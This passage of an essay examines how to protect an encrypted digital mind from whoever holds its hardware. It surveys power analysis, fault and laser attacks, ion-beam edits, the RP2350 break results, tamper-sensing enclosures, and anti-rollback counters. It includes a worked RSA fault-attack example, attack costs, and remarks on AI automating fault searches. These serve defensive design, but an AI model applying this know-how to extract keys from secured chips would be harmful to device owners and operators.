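The main defence is masking, in which the chip splits every secret value into random shares and computes on them separately. Each share reveals nothing by itself, so the attacker has to combine noisy measurements of all of them. With d shares, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as (σ/δ)^(2d). In the same example, the attacker would need 100 million recordings with two shares and a trillion with three. At a thousand recordings a second, collecting them would take ten seconds without masking, 28 hours with two shares and 32 years with three.

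A bank card is safe enough if an attack takes 28 hours, but the holder of a mind's hardware can easily wait that long, and might wait 32 years. A module for a mind should therefore also limit how often it uses a key and replace the key long before anyone could collect enough recordings.

The same analysis works on radio emissions picked up by a small coil near the chip. Shielding and power filters, like those inside the IBM 4758's mesh, weaken both signals.

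### Making a chip err

An attacker who controls a chip's power or clock can make it malfunction to their advantage. Signals take time to pass through transistors. If a clock pulse comes too soon or the voltage dips for an instant, some circuits are ready and others aren't, and the processor may carry out the wrong instruction. Anderson and Kuhn give the example of a loop that sends a fixed number of bytes, counting down as it goes. If a glitch disrupts the countdown, the loop continues and sends the rest of the memory, which may include the keys.

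A single error can also reveal an RSA key. RSA is a signature scheme whose security depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product n is public, as is a number e used to check signatures. To save time, many chips calculate the signature modulo p and modulo q separately and then combine the results. Suppose an error corrupts only the calculation modulo q. Raising the faulty signature s′ to the power e still gives the message m modulo p, but not modulo q. So p divides s′ᵉ − m and q doesn't, and the greatest common divisor of s′ᵉ − m and n is p.

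For example, let p = 5, q = 11, n = 55, e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Suppose an error modulo 11 turns the signature into 8. The attacker computes 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, but a computer can still do this calculation in a fraction of a second.

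Careful programmers have the chip check any signature it produces before releasing it. Designers also add internal clocks and sensors for abnormal voltage or clock speed, though false alarms limit these sensors, as they limit the sensors in a module. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcards with a detector for slow clocks. Card readers' clocks fluctuated so much at power-up that the cards' operating system stopped using the detector.

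### Light through the back of the chip

In 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson mounted a photographer's flashgun on a microscope and used it to switch selected transistors in a working chip. Light frees electric charge in silicon, so a transistor that should be off starts to conduct. With a laser they could aim precisely enough to change the setting that kept a microcontroller locked. They had to remove the packaging but didn't need to break the glass-like layer that protects the chip's surface.

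Later that year, Skorobogatov used a laser on the same microscope to read memory. Shining the laser on a transistor increases the chip's power use if the transistor is off, but not if it is already conducting. Scanning the laser across the chip therefore maps its ones and zeros. This works on static memory, the type in which sealed modules keep their keys, but only while the memory has power.

By 2007 chips typically had seven layers of metal wiring, which blocked light from the front. Attackers turned to the back, because silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.1 micrometres. If the chip's features are smaller than 65 nanometres, attackers first have to thin the chip to 2 to 5 micrometres. The laser spot is about a micrometre wide, some 35 times the nominal feature size of a 28-nanometre chip, yet researchers have flipped single bits in such chips. Anderson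 reported that most smartcards in 2019 used features of about 90 nanometres and the smallest about 65, while the three big makers had announced 40-nanometre products.

The freed charge takes time to disappear, which limits these methods to a few million signals a second. At a million bits a second, reading a petabyte would take about 250 years, and reading a 256-bit key about a quarter of a millisecond. A holder with this equipment would do much better to try to read the key than the mind.

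Transistors also emit a few photons when they switch. In 2008 Julie Ferrigno and Martin Hlaváč used an expensive photon detector to read encryption keys from an outdated microcontroller, but doubted that the method would work on chips with features below 0.12 micrometres. The following year Skorobogatov tried a detector sold to amateur astronomers on the Actel ProASIC3, a modern programmable chip with 0.13-micrometre features. Raising the supply voltage made the chip several times brighter, and he could read the key as it crossed the chip's internal wires.

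Anderson had advised Actel on that chip in 2001, and its designers had included defences against all the attacks they then knew about. Chip makers had also started scattering a chip's logic in a seemingly random arrangement, so that attackers couldn't tell by looking where to aim a laser. Photon emission weakened this common defence too, because the light shows which parts are active while the chip is using its key.

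### Needles and ion beams

Attackers can also make direct electrical contact with a chip's wiring. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard processor using $30 worth of pharmacy supplies. An attacker can read an exposed chip by resting fine needles on the bus, the wires that carry data between processor and memory.

Pay-TV companies responded by storing several keys on each card and using only one at a time, so the others never appeared on the bus. Oliver Kömmerling defeated this by damaging the part of the processor that interprets instructions. The processor could no longer jump around in its program, so it stepped through its memory in order and put everything on the bus. The companies then moved decryption to a separate chip inside the card, but pirates tapped the wire between the two chips.

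In 1995 the chip maker STM added a shield, a sensing line that zigzags across the chip's top metal layer like a miniature tamper mesh. If the line breaks or shorts, the chip overwrites its keys as soon as it has power. Attackers responded by using a focused ion beam, which can cut holes and deposit metal or insulation to within a few tens of nanometres. They can make a hole through the shield, line it with insulation and bring out a contact from the wire below, leaving the sensing line intact. Some makers add hard coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride, which force the beam's operator to work slowly to avoid damaging the chip with accumulated charge.

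Anderson calls such an attack straightforward if the shield has no power. The attacker can therefore edit the chip while it is off, then switch it on and read the signal. Keeping the key in battery-backed memory prevents this, because switching the chip off destroys the key. Storing it in flash or deriving it from a PUF doesn't prevent the attack, unless the editing also changes the material from which the device derives the key.

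### Reading a dead chip

In 2016 Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods found a way to automate reading flash memory with an electron microscope, by carefully preparing the chip and processing the images. Flash stores each bit as the presence or absence of a few hundred electrons, while the microscope fires billions, and Anderson's group used to compare this kind of readout with "reading a palimpsest with a blowlamp". The 2016 method could read the 256K of flash in a typical smartcard with about six wrong bits. At that rate, a 256-bit key would be read correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

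The chip has no power during this attack, so no sensor can respond. Designers can encrypt the flash, but they then have to keep the key somewhere else. Skorobogatov used the technique on an insulin pump to help diabetics who wanted to control their own treatment.

An attacker can also copy a chip's circuits by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn reported that a Cambridge team had done this to Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and that such work usually used up about six chips. By 2020, laboratories in China charged 30 cents per logic gate. A typical smartcard has 100,000 gates, so for $30,000 an attacker could buy a simulation of one and search it for weaknesses without touching the original.

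Some designers camouflage their circuits to make the photographs misleading. For example, they change the impurities in a transistor so that it looks normal but is always on or off. Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues (2019), in *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, liken this to encryption, in which the attacker knows the method but lacks the key. But they also list a cheap imaging technique that can detect such changes, and note that the manufacturer knows the whole layout. A mind may need protection for decades, so its safety shouldn't depend on a design staying secret that long.

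Anderson considers layer-by-layer readout of limited interest when every device has a different key, because it destroys the device. Losing the chip is less of an obstacle for a mind's holder, who needs only the key from it if the encrypted mind is stored on separate drives.

A root secret stored in fuses isn't necessarily safe from software either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that extracts such a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors without physical tampering. The attack exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run the attacker's code on the security processor, then uses another flaw to read the fuses.

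### A chip whose maker invited attacks

In August 2024 the computer maker Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with glitch detectors, memory for secrets and secure boot, which runs only software with the right signature. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from it. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries and a separate break by Hextree, a team the company had hired to test the chip.

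| Attacker | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting power to the memory for secrets | Corrupted settings reopened the debugging port, which gave access to the secret |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | A skipped instruction let unsigned software run |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse through the back | The signature check examined a different, validly signed program |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Two disturbed instructions left the secret memory unlocked |
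| IOActive | Ion beam, with the chip off | Partial readout of stored bits |

At their highest sensitivity, the glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make attacks feasible. The laser and electromagnetic pulses affected such small areas that the detectors didn't respond. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated both the detectors and the difficulty of injecting several faults reliably. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) provides the manufacturing files for Courdesses's home-built laser system. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such systems below €1,000.

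IOActive used an ion beam to attack antifuses, which engineers had considered much harder to read than flash. The beam showed only whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1, so Raspberry Pi suggests storing every secret bit as either 01 or 10, which look identical to this attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacks and proposes further defences.

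The company's revised chip, the A4, fixed several of the flaws, but the security laboratory Ledger Donjon broke it too in September 2026. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the team used photon emission to find the circuit that controls debugging, then turned debugging back on with laser pulses at two nearby points. They recovered a secret even though the owner's settings had permanently disabled debugging. The attack used about $250,000 worth of laboratory equipment, though someone may find a cheaper way.

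The RP2350's masked AES encryption, which also shuffles the order of its operations, has done better. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a power-analysis attack on it, and the company's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months. Raspberry Pi then switched off the shuffling to make the attack easier and later extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. Its own engineers could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but couldn't use this to narrow the search for an ordinary key. This is encouraging for masking, although $20,000 may not attract many of the people able to break it.

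### What attacks cost, and Anderson's three verdicts

The reported costs depend heavily on the target.

| Work | Does the chip have to be running? | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a focused ion beam | Not for editing | About $100 an hour in 2020 | Anderson |
| Copying a smartcard's circuits | No | About $30,000 in 2020 | Anderson |
| Home-built laser for fault attacks | Yes | Under €1,000 in 2025 | Keysight |
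| Photon-emission and laser laboratory | Yes | About $250,000 in 2026 | Ledger Donjon |
| Interposer for DDR4 memory | Yes | Under €50 in 2025 | KU Leuven |
| Interposer set-up for DDR5 memory | Yes | Under $1,000 in 2025 | Chuang and colleagues |

Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that a focused ion beam machine cost several million dollars, though even then attackers could rent time on one. The table's largest recent drop in cost is for memory-bus attacks, from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000. The earlier estimate was too high, which explains part of the drop.

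Anderson has assessed smartcard security in three editions of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of no technology that could make a smartcard "resistant to penetration by a skilled and determined attacker". In 2007 he called this "still almost true", but said an attacker might now be delayed by perhaps a year, spend over a million dollars, and still fail. He credited pay-TV companies and banks with the improvement.

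By the 2020 edition, he thought attackers were starting to catch up. Security chips had mostly stayed at features of about 100 nanometres, while makers of test equipment were preparing for features of 9 nanometres. More manufacturers were also adding modest security to ordinary products, which gave students plenty of chips to practise on. He expected the cost of cloning a smartcard to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands.

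The successful attacks on the RP2350 fit that forecast, but they are weak evidence about the best smartcards because the chip is a general-purpose microcontroller. Anderson's conclusions are also about single chips that an attacker can handle freely. A chip inside a powered tamper mesh is much harder to attack, since most of these methods require bringing a needle, lens or coil close to it. Power analysis may still work from outside if the module's filter lets enough of the signal through.

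### What AI could take over

Much of a reverse engineer's work takes place on a computer. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to find keys in recordings of a chip's power use, including recordings misaligned by the chip's random delays. Software also already does part of the work of turning microscope images into a circuit diagram.

Fault attacks take a lot of searching. Muench spent several months on his RP2350 attack, with many dead ends, and had to find the few instructions that would unlock the chip if skipped. An AI system could search a chip's start-up program for such instructions, test the candidates in a simulator and leave only the most promising for the laboratory. Raspberry Pi's second challenge includes an emulator that lets people without measuring equipment try virtual power-analysis attacks, and an AI system could use it too.

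The attacker would still have to thin the silicon, position the laser and keep the chip powered throughout. These steps take equipment and skill, and a mistake could destroy the only chip that holds the key.

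## Enclosing a computer large enough to run a mind

IBM could seal the 4758 in resin because the card gave off little heat and needed only a thin cable through its mesh. A computer running a mind would be much harder to seal. Nobody knows how much hardware it would need, but today's AI processors give some idea of the problem. According to Petrie and Aarne, one Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Its predecessor, the H100, can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring processors and about three terabytes a second with its own memory.

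A designer has to decide how much of the computer's hardware to put inside one security boundary, the closed surface within which secrets may exist unencrypted.

### From a chip to a building

Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 processors of the B200's generation, with two on each board and two boards in each tray. The designer could seal each processor with its memory, or seal a board, a tray, the rack or the whole building. The table compares these choices for a mind that fills one rack, assuming that each processor holds an equal share of the mind and has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year.

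| Sealed unit | Processors inside | Heat from the processors | Links that need encryption | Exposed by one breach | Chance of a year without a failed processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with its memory | 1 | 1.2 kW | All links between processors | 1.4 per cent of the mind | 95 per cent |
| Board | 2 | 2.4 kW | Links between boards | 2.8 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | Links between trays | 5.6 per cent | 81 per cent |
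| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | Links leaving the rack | The whole mind | 2.5 per cent |
| Building | 16,000 | 19 MW | Links leaving the building | Every mind inside | Practically none |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and install, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular processor. A large enclosure also keeps most of the cabling inside, which helps because any cable that crosses the boundary can carry secrets out. The newsletter *Hacking the “unhackable” chips* describes an attack in which someone aims radio waves at a shielded device and measures the reflections through its power cable. However, a larger enclosure also has more surface where an attacker can look for a flaw, and one success exposes everything inside.

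Enclosing a whole building makes repairs easiest, since technicians can work inside it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of measures for protecting AI models, calls for entrances that stop anyone slipping in behind an employee, protected cable routes, and shielding against stray radio signals. It puts the most sensitive machines in shielded racks and lets data be decrypted only inside the AI processor. Someone who seized the building would control its entrances and could open the racks, so only the protection in the processors would remain.

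### Parts that fail inside a sealed box

If each of the 72 processors in a sealed rack has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them last the year is 0.95^72, or about 2.5 per cent. On average, 3.6 would fail. The assumed 5 per cent rate doesn't look especially pessimistic. Petrie and Aarne report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every five years of processor time. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. An interruption doesn't always mean that a part needs replacing, but cables and power supplies fail as well as processors, and nobody can reach any of them in a sealed box.

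The designer could include spare processors, much as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. To have a 99 per cent chance of 72 working processors after five years, the box would need to start with about 106, or about 250 for twenty years. Spares are easiest to use when every processor connects to central switches, as in the NVL72. In a grid, which Google uses for its AI processors, a dead processor also disrupts the routes between the others.

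If each processor has its own enclosure, a technician can unplug a failed one and insert a replacement without opening any enclosure. The other processors would have to check that the replacement was genuine before sending it any part of the mind.

### Carrying the heat out

The resin around a conventional tamper mesh conducts heat badly. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, estimated how much power a processor could use underneath it. To push a heat flow P through a layer of thickness L and area A, the two sides must differ in temperature by

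ΔT = PL / (kA),

where k is the material's thermal conductivity. They considered a layer of thermally conductive epoxy five millimetres thick and five centimetres square. With k at about one watt per metre per degree, each watt adds two degrees. A processor that can run 60 degrees hotter than the air could therefore use only 30 watts, compared with 600 under a good ordinary cooler. A B200 at full power would have to be 2,400 degrees hotter than its surroundings.

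Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the boundary either between the chip and its cooler or outside the cooler. A boundary between the chip and cooler has to be very thin. Even a tenth of a millimetre of the same epoxy would add 48 degrees at 1,200 watts, so the designer would need a material that conducts heat better. If the boundary is outside the cooler, the heat has to leave the enclosure in a moving fluid or through a metal wall.

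Removing 1,200 watts of heat with air that warms by ten degrees requires a flow of about 100 litres a second. An opening large enough for that much air could also let in a needle. Petrie and Aarne propose filling the opening with metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, and using radio to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape.

Water could remove the same heat at about 0.03 litres a second, through a pipe a few millimetres wide. The whole rack would need about two litres a second. The pipe could pass through a barrier similar to the foam, or the water inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to outside water through a metal wall. A closed loop leaves no opening for a tool, but the wall still needs sensors to detect drilling.

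The holder would control the outside water in either design. Very cold water could preserve the memory's contents through a power cut, so the temperature alarms have to be close to the memory. The holder could also turn the water off, so the processors would have to shut down before they overheated.

### Detecting a needle by radio

Wrapping a fine mesh around a whole server would be expensive, and the mesh would be difficult to open and reseal. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested an alarm that needs only a metal case, two antennas and some radio equipment. One antenna sends radio waves, which bounce around inside the case before reaching the other. An object pushed into the case changes the pattern of echoes.

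The laboratory version measures the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares it with a reference taken when the case was intact. If the strength at one frequency was a in the reference and is now b, the deviation is

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

The value d is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 as a and b move apart. If the signal halves, d is 0.2. The formula depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a weak frequency counts as much as a strong one. The alarm goes off when the average of d over all frequencies passes a threshold.

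Staat and colleagues used a robot to push medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. A running server is harder to monitor because its fans move and its temperature varies. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a one-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into a working Dell server while the processors alternated between idling and full load. To reduce the effect of these changes, the team ignored the 30 per cent of frequencies that had varied most in an earlier trial without needles. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with laboratory equipment, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than $5 each.

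The system raised no false alarms in these results, but the team had chosen the threshold to exclude them. Ten days would be a short trial even with a threshold fixed beforehand. If false alarms came at random, about once every 3.3 days, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in ten days. The alarm would need a much longer trial before a mind's only key depended on it.

The 117 positions were also in the part of the server that the radio covered well. The team left out most of another 50 or so because the server's internal structure shielded them from the antennas. More antennas could help, but the method is also weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall, here up to 3.5 centimetres. The server's main circuit board is near the bottom of the case, so an attacker might reach it from below without being noticed.

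All the needles were metal, and Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. A fast attacker might also gain some time, because one measurement takes 250 milliseconds with the laboratory equipment and 700 milliseconds with the cheap chips.

Repairs are simpler than with a mesh set in resin. Staff can open the case, replace a part, close it and record a new reference. The system would have to require a secret key before accepting the new reference, because otherwise the holder could do the same.

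### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann solve the heat problem by keeping the mesh moving. A cage of ordinary circuit boards spins around a stationary computer at about 1,000 revolutions a minute. The boards carry a coarse mesh that sweeps past every part of the computer once per turn, so the cage can have gaps that let air through. Power and data enter through a hollow shaft.

To bypass the mesh, an attacker has to stop the cage or move with it. An accelerometer on the cage measures the outward acceleration, ω²r, where ω is the angular speed and r is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions a minute and ten centimetres, this is over 100 g. Halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter, so the sensor can easily detect braking. Ordinary vibration shouldn't trigger it, since it produces far less than 100 g.

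A robot could spin with the cage, but it would have to match the cage's speed to within about 0.05 revolutions a minute to keep a tool within a five-millimetre window for ten seconds. It would then have to disable the mesh and cut an opening while spinning. Götte and Scheuermann consider this infeasible, though they didn't test it.

Their prototype used circuit boards and a motor from a small drone. The prototype spun at more than 1,000 revolutions a minute, but vibrated so much that they clamped it to a workbench. Above 300 revolutions a minute, the corrected accelerometer readings were within 0.5 per cent of the expected values. The prototype therefore shows that a cheap sensor can monitor the rotation, but it provides little evidence of how well the mesh would resist an attacker.

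The cage's mesh moves slowly at the shaft, so an attacker might slip a tool inside there. An additional disc, spinning separately inside the cage, would leave less room for this. The prototype has space for only one or two Raspberry Pi computers. A cage around a rack would need a radius of roughly 70 centimetres, and at 1,000 revolutions a minute its edge would move at about 260 kilometres an hour. Slowing the cage to 360 revolutions a minute would still subject its edge to 100 g, but someone working ten centimetres from the axis would feel only about 15 g, which a person can briefly tolerate. The design therefore seems better suited to a tray than to a rack.

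The cage has to keep turning while the computer is in storage or transit. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the motor would use about 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would run it for ten hours. Before a repair, the operator would have to issue a cryptographic token that lets a technician stop the cage during a set period. Afterwards, the operator could use the machine's secret identity to check that the repair had gone as planned. Someone who captured both the hardware and the operator's keys could issue the same token.

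### Enclosures for AI processors

Petrie and Aarne's report on AI agreements, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, pairs an enclosure with a small processor that checks what the AI hardware is doing. The enclosure could detect intrusion with a mesh, with radio, or with a key derived from its own material. Any one of several sensors could trigger the response, so disabling one circuit wouldn't prevent it. Each unit could also send frequent messages confirming it was intact, and a missing message would prompt an investigation.

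In April 2025 they counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They still judged that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They cite no case of a state doing so, but the judgment is reasonable because a state can far outspend the laboratories that have failed to break them.

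An enclosure strong enough to help enforce a treaty on AI development may be too weak to protect a digital mind. A government that wanted to escape the treaty's limits might have to break into thousands of processors, so making each one expensive to break into could deter it. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data might require breaking into only one. The first project they propose is also a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think engineers could deploy within one to three years. It would reveal tampering but wouldn't stop whoever holds the computer from breaking in.

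TamperSec, a company described in a recruitment notice by jonathan h, is also working on enclosures meant to prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. A team listed by PL Network is designing open tamper-proof computing hardware and has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Neither announcement includes results from attacks on a prototype. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented tests of commercially available products for making graphics processors self-destruct. Self-destruction could be the response to an alarm, but the enclosure would still have to detect the intruder.

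*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip to prevent unauthorised use. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable a great many of them to run the chip without permission, so the circuits might stop someone who has the chip from running a mind on it. They wouldn't keep the mind's key secret, though, because an attacker would have to read only one copy.

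### What encrypted links cost

If each processor has its own enclosure, it has to encrypt everything it sends to the others. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate of the work this would take on an H100. They assumed AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and adds a code for detecting changes. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they rounded to 50 operations. The code adds half as much again, for a total of about 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share of its computing needed is

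75 × (bytes per second) / (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, which connects neighbouring processors | 900 gigabytes | 3 per cent |
| Main memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11 per cent |
| PCIe, which leads to the rest of the computer and the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5 per cent |

Encrypting all three would take about 15 per cent. But an H100's main memory is in the same package as the processor, so one enclosure can hold both. Then only NVLink and PCIe need encryption, which takes about 4 per cent. Dedicated circuits could do this instead of the main processor, and could do most of the work before the data arrived, so the delay could be small. Network cards already have such circuits, though NVLink would need nine times their capacity.

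Commercial hardware already encrypts links on this scale. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, presented in January 2026, encrypts the connections among all its 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors. The weak points are the processors at the ends of those links. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that confidential computing on graphics processors isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, who may be able to extract the keys.

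Encryption also leaves the amount and timing of the traffic visible. AES-GCM needs a different number for each message it encrypts under the same key. If the holder returned a processor to an earlier state, the processor might use a number twice, which could expose the data, so the links are only safe if the processors can't be rewound.

### One large box or many small ones

Based on these figures, sealing each processor with its memory and encrypting the links is better than sealing a whole rack. It takes about 4 per cent of the computing capacity, whereas a sealed rack would need 47 per cent more processors to have a good chance of lasting five years. The small enclosures are also easier to replace, and each needs to release only 1.2 kilowatts of heat.

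The damage from a breach is limited only if each processor has its own key and receives only its own share of the mind. If all 72 processors held the master key, an attacker would need to break into just one. With a 5 per cent chance of success on each, and independent attempts, the attacker would have a 97.5 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

Petrie and Aarne's proposed method for linking processors has a milder form of this weakness. Each processor encrypts all its outgoing data with one key and gives that key to every recipient. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can therefore read whatever its senders transmit to anyone. A separate key for each pair of processors would prevent this and take up only about two kilobytes per processor, but a processor sending the same data to many others would have to encrypt it separately for each.

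Separate keys are less useful against a holder who has practised on other processors and found a reliable attack. If the attack worked on 90 per cent of the enclosures, the holder would get about nine-tenths of the mind, which might be enough to run it. To prevent this, the remaining processors could erase their keys when one stopped responding. But with 3.6 ordinary failures expected each year, one would soon trigger the erasure and destroy the mind.

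A radio alarm in the case around each tray could help distinguish a failed processor from an attack. If a processor went silent while the case appeared intact, the others could treat it as a failure and keep running, but if the radio had also detected an intruder, they could erase their keys. The radio's blind spots would matter less, because an attacker who got through the case would still have to break into the enclosures inside. Those enclosures remain the hardest part to build, because they would have to detect a fine needle while letting out 1,200 watts of heat. Neither the radio tests nor the spinning prototype involved a processor that hot.

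## Preventing copies and rewinds with a small sealed counter

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that copying an iPhone 5c's memory chip could provide a way into the phone, using parts that cost less than $100. In March of that year, the director of the FBI had told reporters that this method, which had been suggested for getting into a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c, didn't work.

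The phone encrypts its data with keys that depend on the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the main processor. Software on the phone can't read that number, so an attacker has to try passcodes on the phone itself. After five wrong codes, the phone makes the user wait about five seconds, then one minute, and eventually an hour. The owner can also set it to erase everything after ten wrong codes.

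The phone kept its count of wrong codes on a separate flash memory chip. Skorobogatov removed the chip, put it on a connector and copied its contents. He then entered six wrong codes, switched off the phone and restored the chip's earlier contents. When the phone restarted, it had no record of the six guesses. Each round took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours. Preparing copies of the chip in advance would halve that time, and a six-digit code would then take about three months.

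Skorobogatov only put back data that the phone itself had written, without breaking its encryption or extracting its secret number. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes the same weakness in cloud servers with trusted execution environments. An attacker can crash the protected program, restore an older version of its disk and restart the program, which can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash. The holder of a digital mind could do the same with the drives that store it, however well the mind is encrypted.

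### Why encryption can't prevent a rewind

A classical computer (any computer that isn't a quantum computer) stores everything as bits. Anyone who can read the bits can copy them perfectly, even if they can't decrypt them.

If a mind's program keeps a tally of how often it has run, restoring an old state also restores the old tally. If the program checks the time instead, the holder can give it a false time. Any check the program makes can depend only on its stored state and its inputs, and the holder can restore an old state and choose the inputs. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) concludes that a program that can run only once can't consist of software alone.

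This limits what obfuscation can do in *Secure homes for digital people*. Christiano's obfuscated program contains a secret key. At each step it checks the signature on the mind's saved state, decrypts the state, runs the mind for a moment, and then encrypts and signs the result. The holder can't forge or edit a state, but can return to any genuine one and continue with a different input.

Christiano imagines an attacker trying a billion different inputs on the same saved mind until one gets the desired response. If each input had a one-in-a-million chance of winning the mind's trust, about a thousand would succeed. The mind would remember only its current conversation. In an earlier run, it might have given away a secret that the attacker could now use to pose as a friend.

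### A device that numbers each input

Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that contains a signing key and a counter. When someone gives the device an input x, it signs x together with the counter's current value k, then raises the counter by one. The mind's program tracks how many steps it has taken and advances only if the input carries a signature with the right number.

Suppose the mind has reached step 1,000 and the holder sends it a friendly greeting. The device signs the greeting with the number 1,000 and moves on to 1,001. If the holder then restores the mind to step 1,000 and tries a threat instead, the device will sign the threat only with 1,001, and the mind's program will reject it.

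The device also has to sign each step at which no message arrives. Otherwise, the holder could rewind the mind and run it again without a message it had received. The counter therefore has to keep advancing for as long as the mind runs, though the device can sign a short hash of each input instead of handling the whole input.

This prevents the holder from giving the mind two different histories, but not from repeating the same one. The holder can record the signed inputs, restore an old state and play them back. The holder would learn nothing new from an exact repeat, but a cruel holder could put the mind through the same bad hour a thousand times. An external device can't prevent this on a classical computer, because the holder can also record everything the device sends. A sealed processor could prevent it if it ran part of the mind and kept its own record of how far the mind had got.

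The mind can still agree to be copied. It needs the public key of another device, which it uses to set up the copy with a counter of its own. Ideally the manufacturer would sign the public keys of all its devices so that the mind could recognise a genuine one. A trusted person elsewhere could also do the signing, but each new input would then have to go to that person and back, and a holder could cut the connection.

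### Counters in existing computers

Computers already contain monotonic counters, which can go up but not down. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains how a program can use one to detect a rewind. Whenever the program saves its state, the processor signs a digest of the state together with the counter's value. When the program later reads the saved state, it rejects that state if the signed value doesn't match the counter.

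A power cut at the wrong moment can cause a false alarm. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that if the machine crashes after the counter goes up but before it saves the new value, the crash looks exactly like an attack. A mind with this protection might then never start again. Christiano's device handles crashes better because it signs inputs rather than saved states. The mind can restart from an older state and catch up by replaying the signed inputs, if somebody has kept all of them.

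Many counters also allow only a limited number of increments. The table shows how long three types would last, calculated from figures collected by Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) in *CRISP*.

| Counter | Time per increment | Usage limit | Life at one increment a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment | 80–250 milliseconds | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| Trusted Platform Module | About 25 milliseconds | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 3.5 to 16 days |
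| Replay-protected block in flash storage | About 20 milliseconds | 4.3 billion | 136 years |

At full speed, the flash counter would last about 2.7 years. A counter that four servers keep jointly is faster and has no usage limit, but a seized mind might be unable to reach the servers.

To use the counter less often, the machine could collect a second's worth of inputs and have them signed together. The mind would then perceive everything up to a second late. It could avoid the delay by acting on inputs before the device signed them, similar to a method Hartono and colleagues use for saved files, but the holder could then rewind anything since the last signature. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, one second would contain almost 17 minutes of experience, long enough for the holder to try many versions of a conversation.

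### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed an even simpler device, called a one-time memory. It holds two secret keys, reveals whichever one the user asks for, and then reveals nothing more. They use it to build a one-time program, which a user can run only once, on an input of their choice.

The program is a scrambled circuit in which every input bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The user gets only one key from each memory, so they can run the circuit on only one input. But the scrambled circuit is as large as the whole computation, so running a mind this way would require an enormous new circuit for every period of its life.

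The memory needs little protection. It has to keep one bit that records whether anyone has used it, and an attacker may read this bit but must not be able to change it. The device must also not leak memory that it never accesses. Since the device never accesses the unchosen key, power analysis can't reveal that key.

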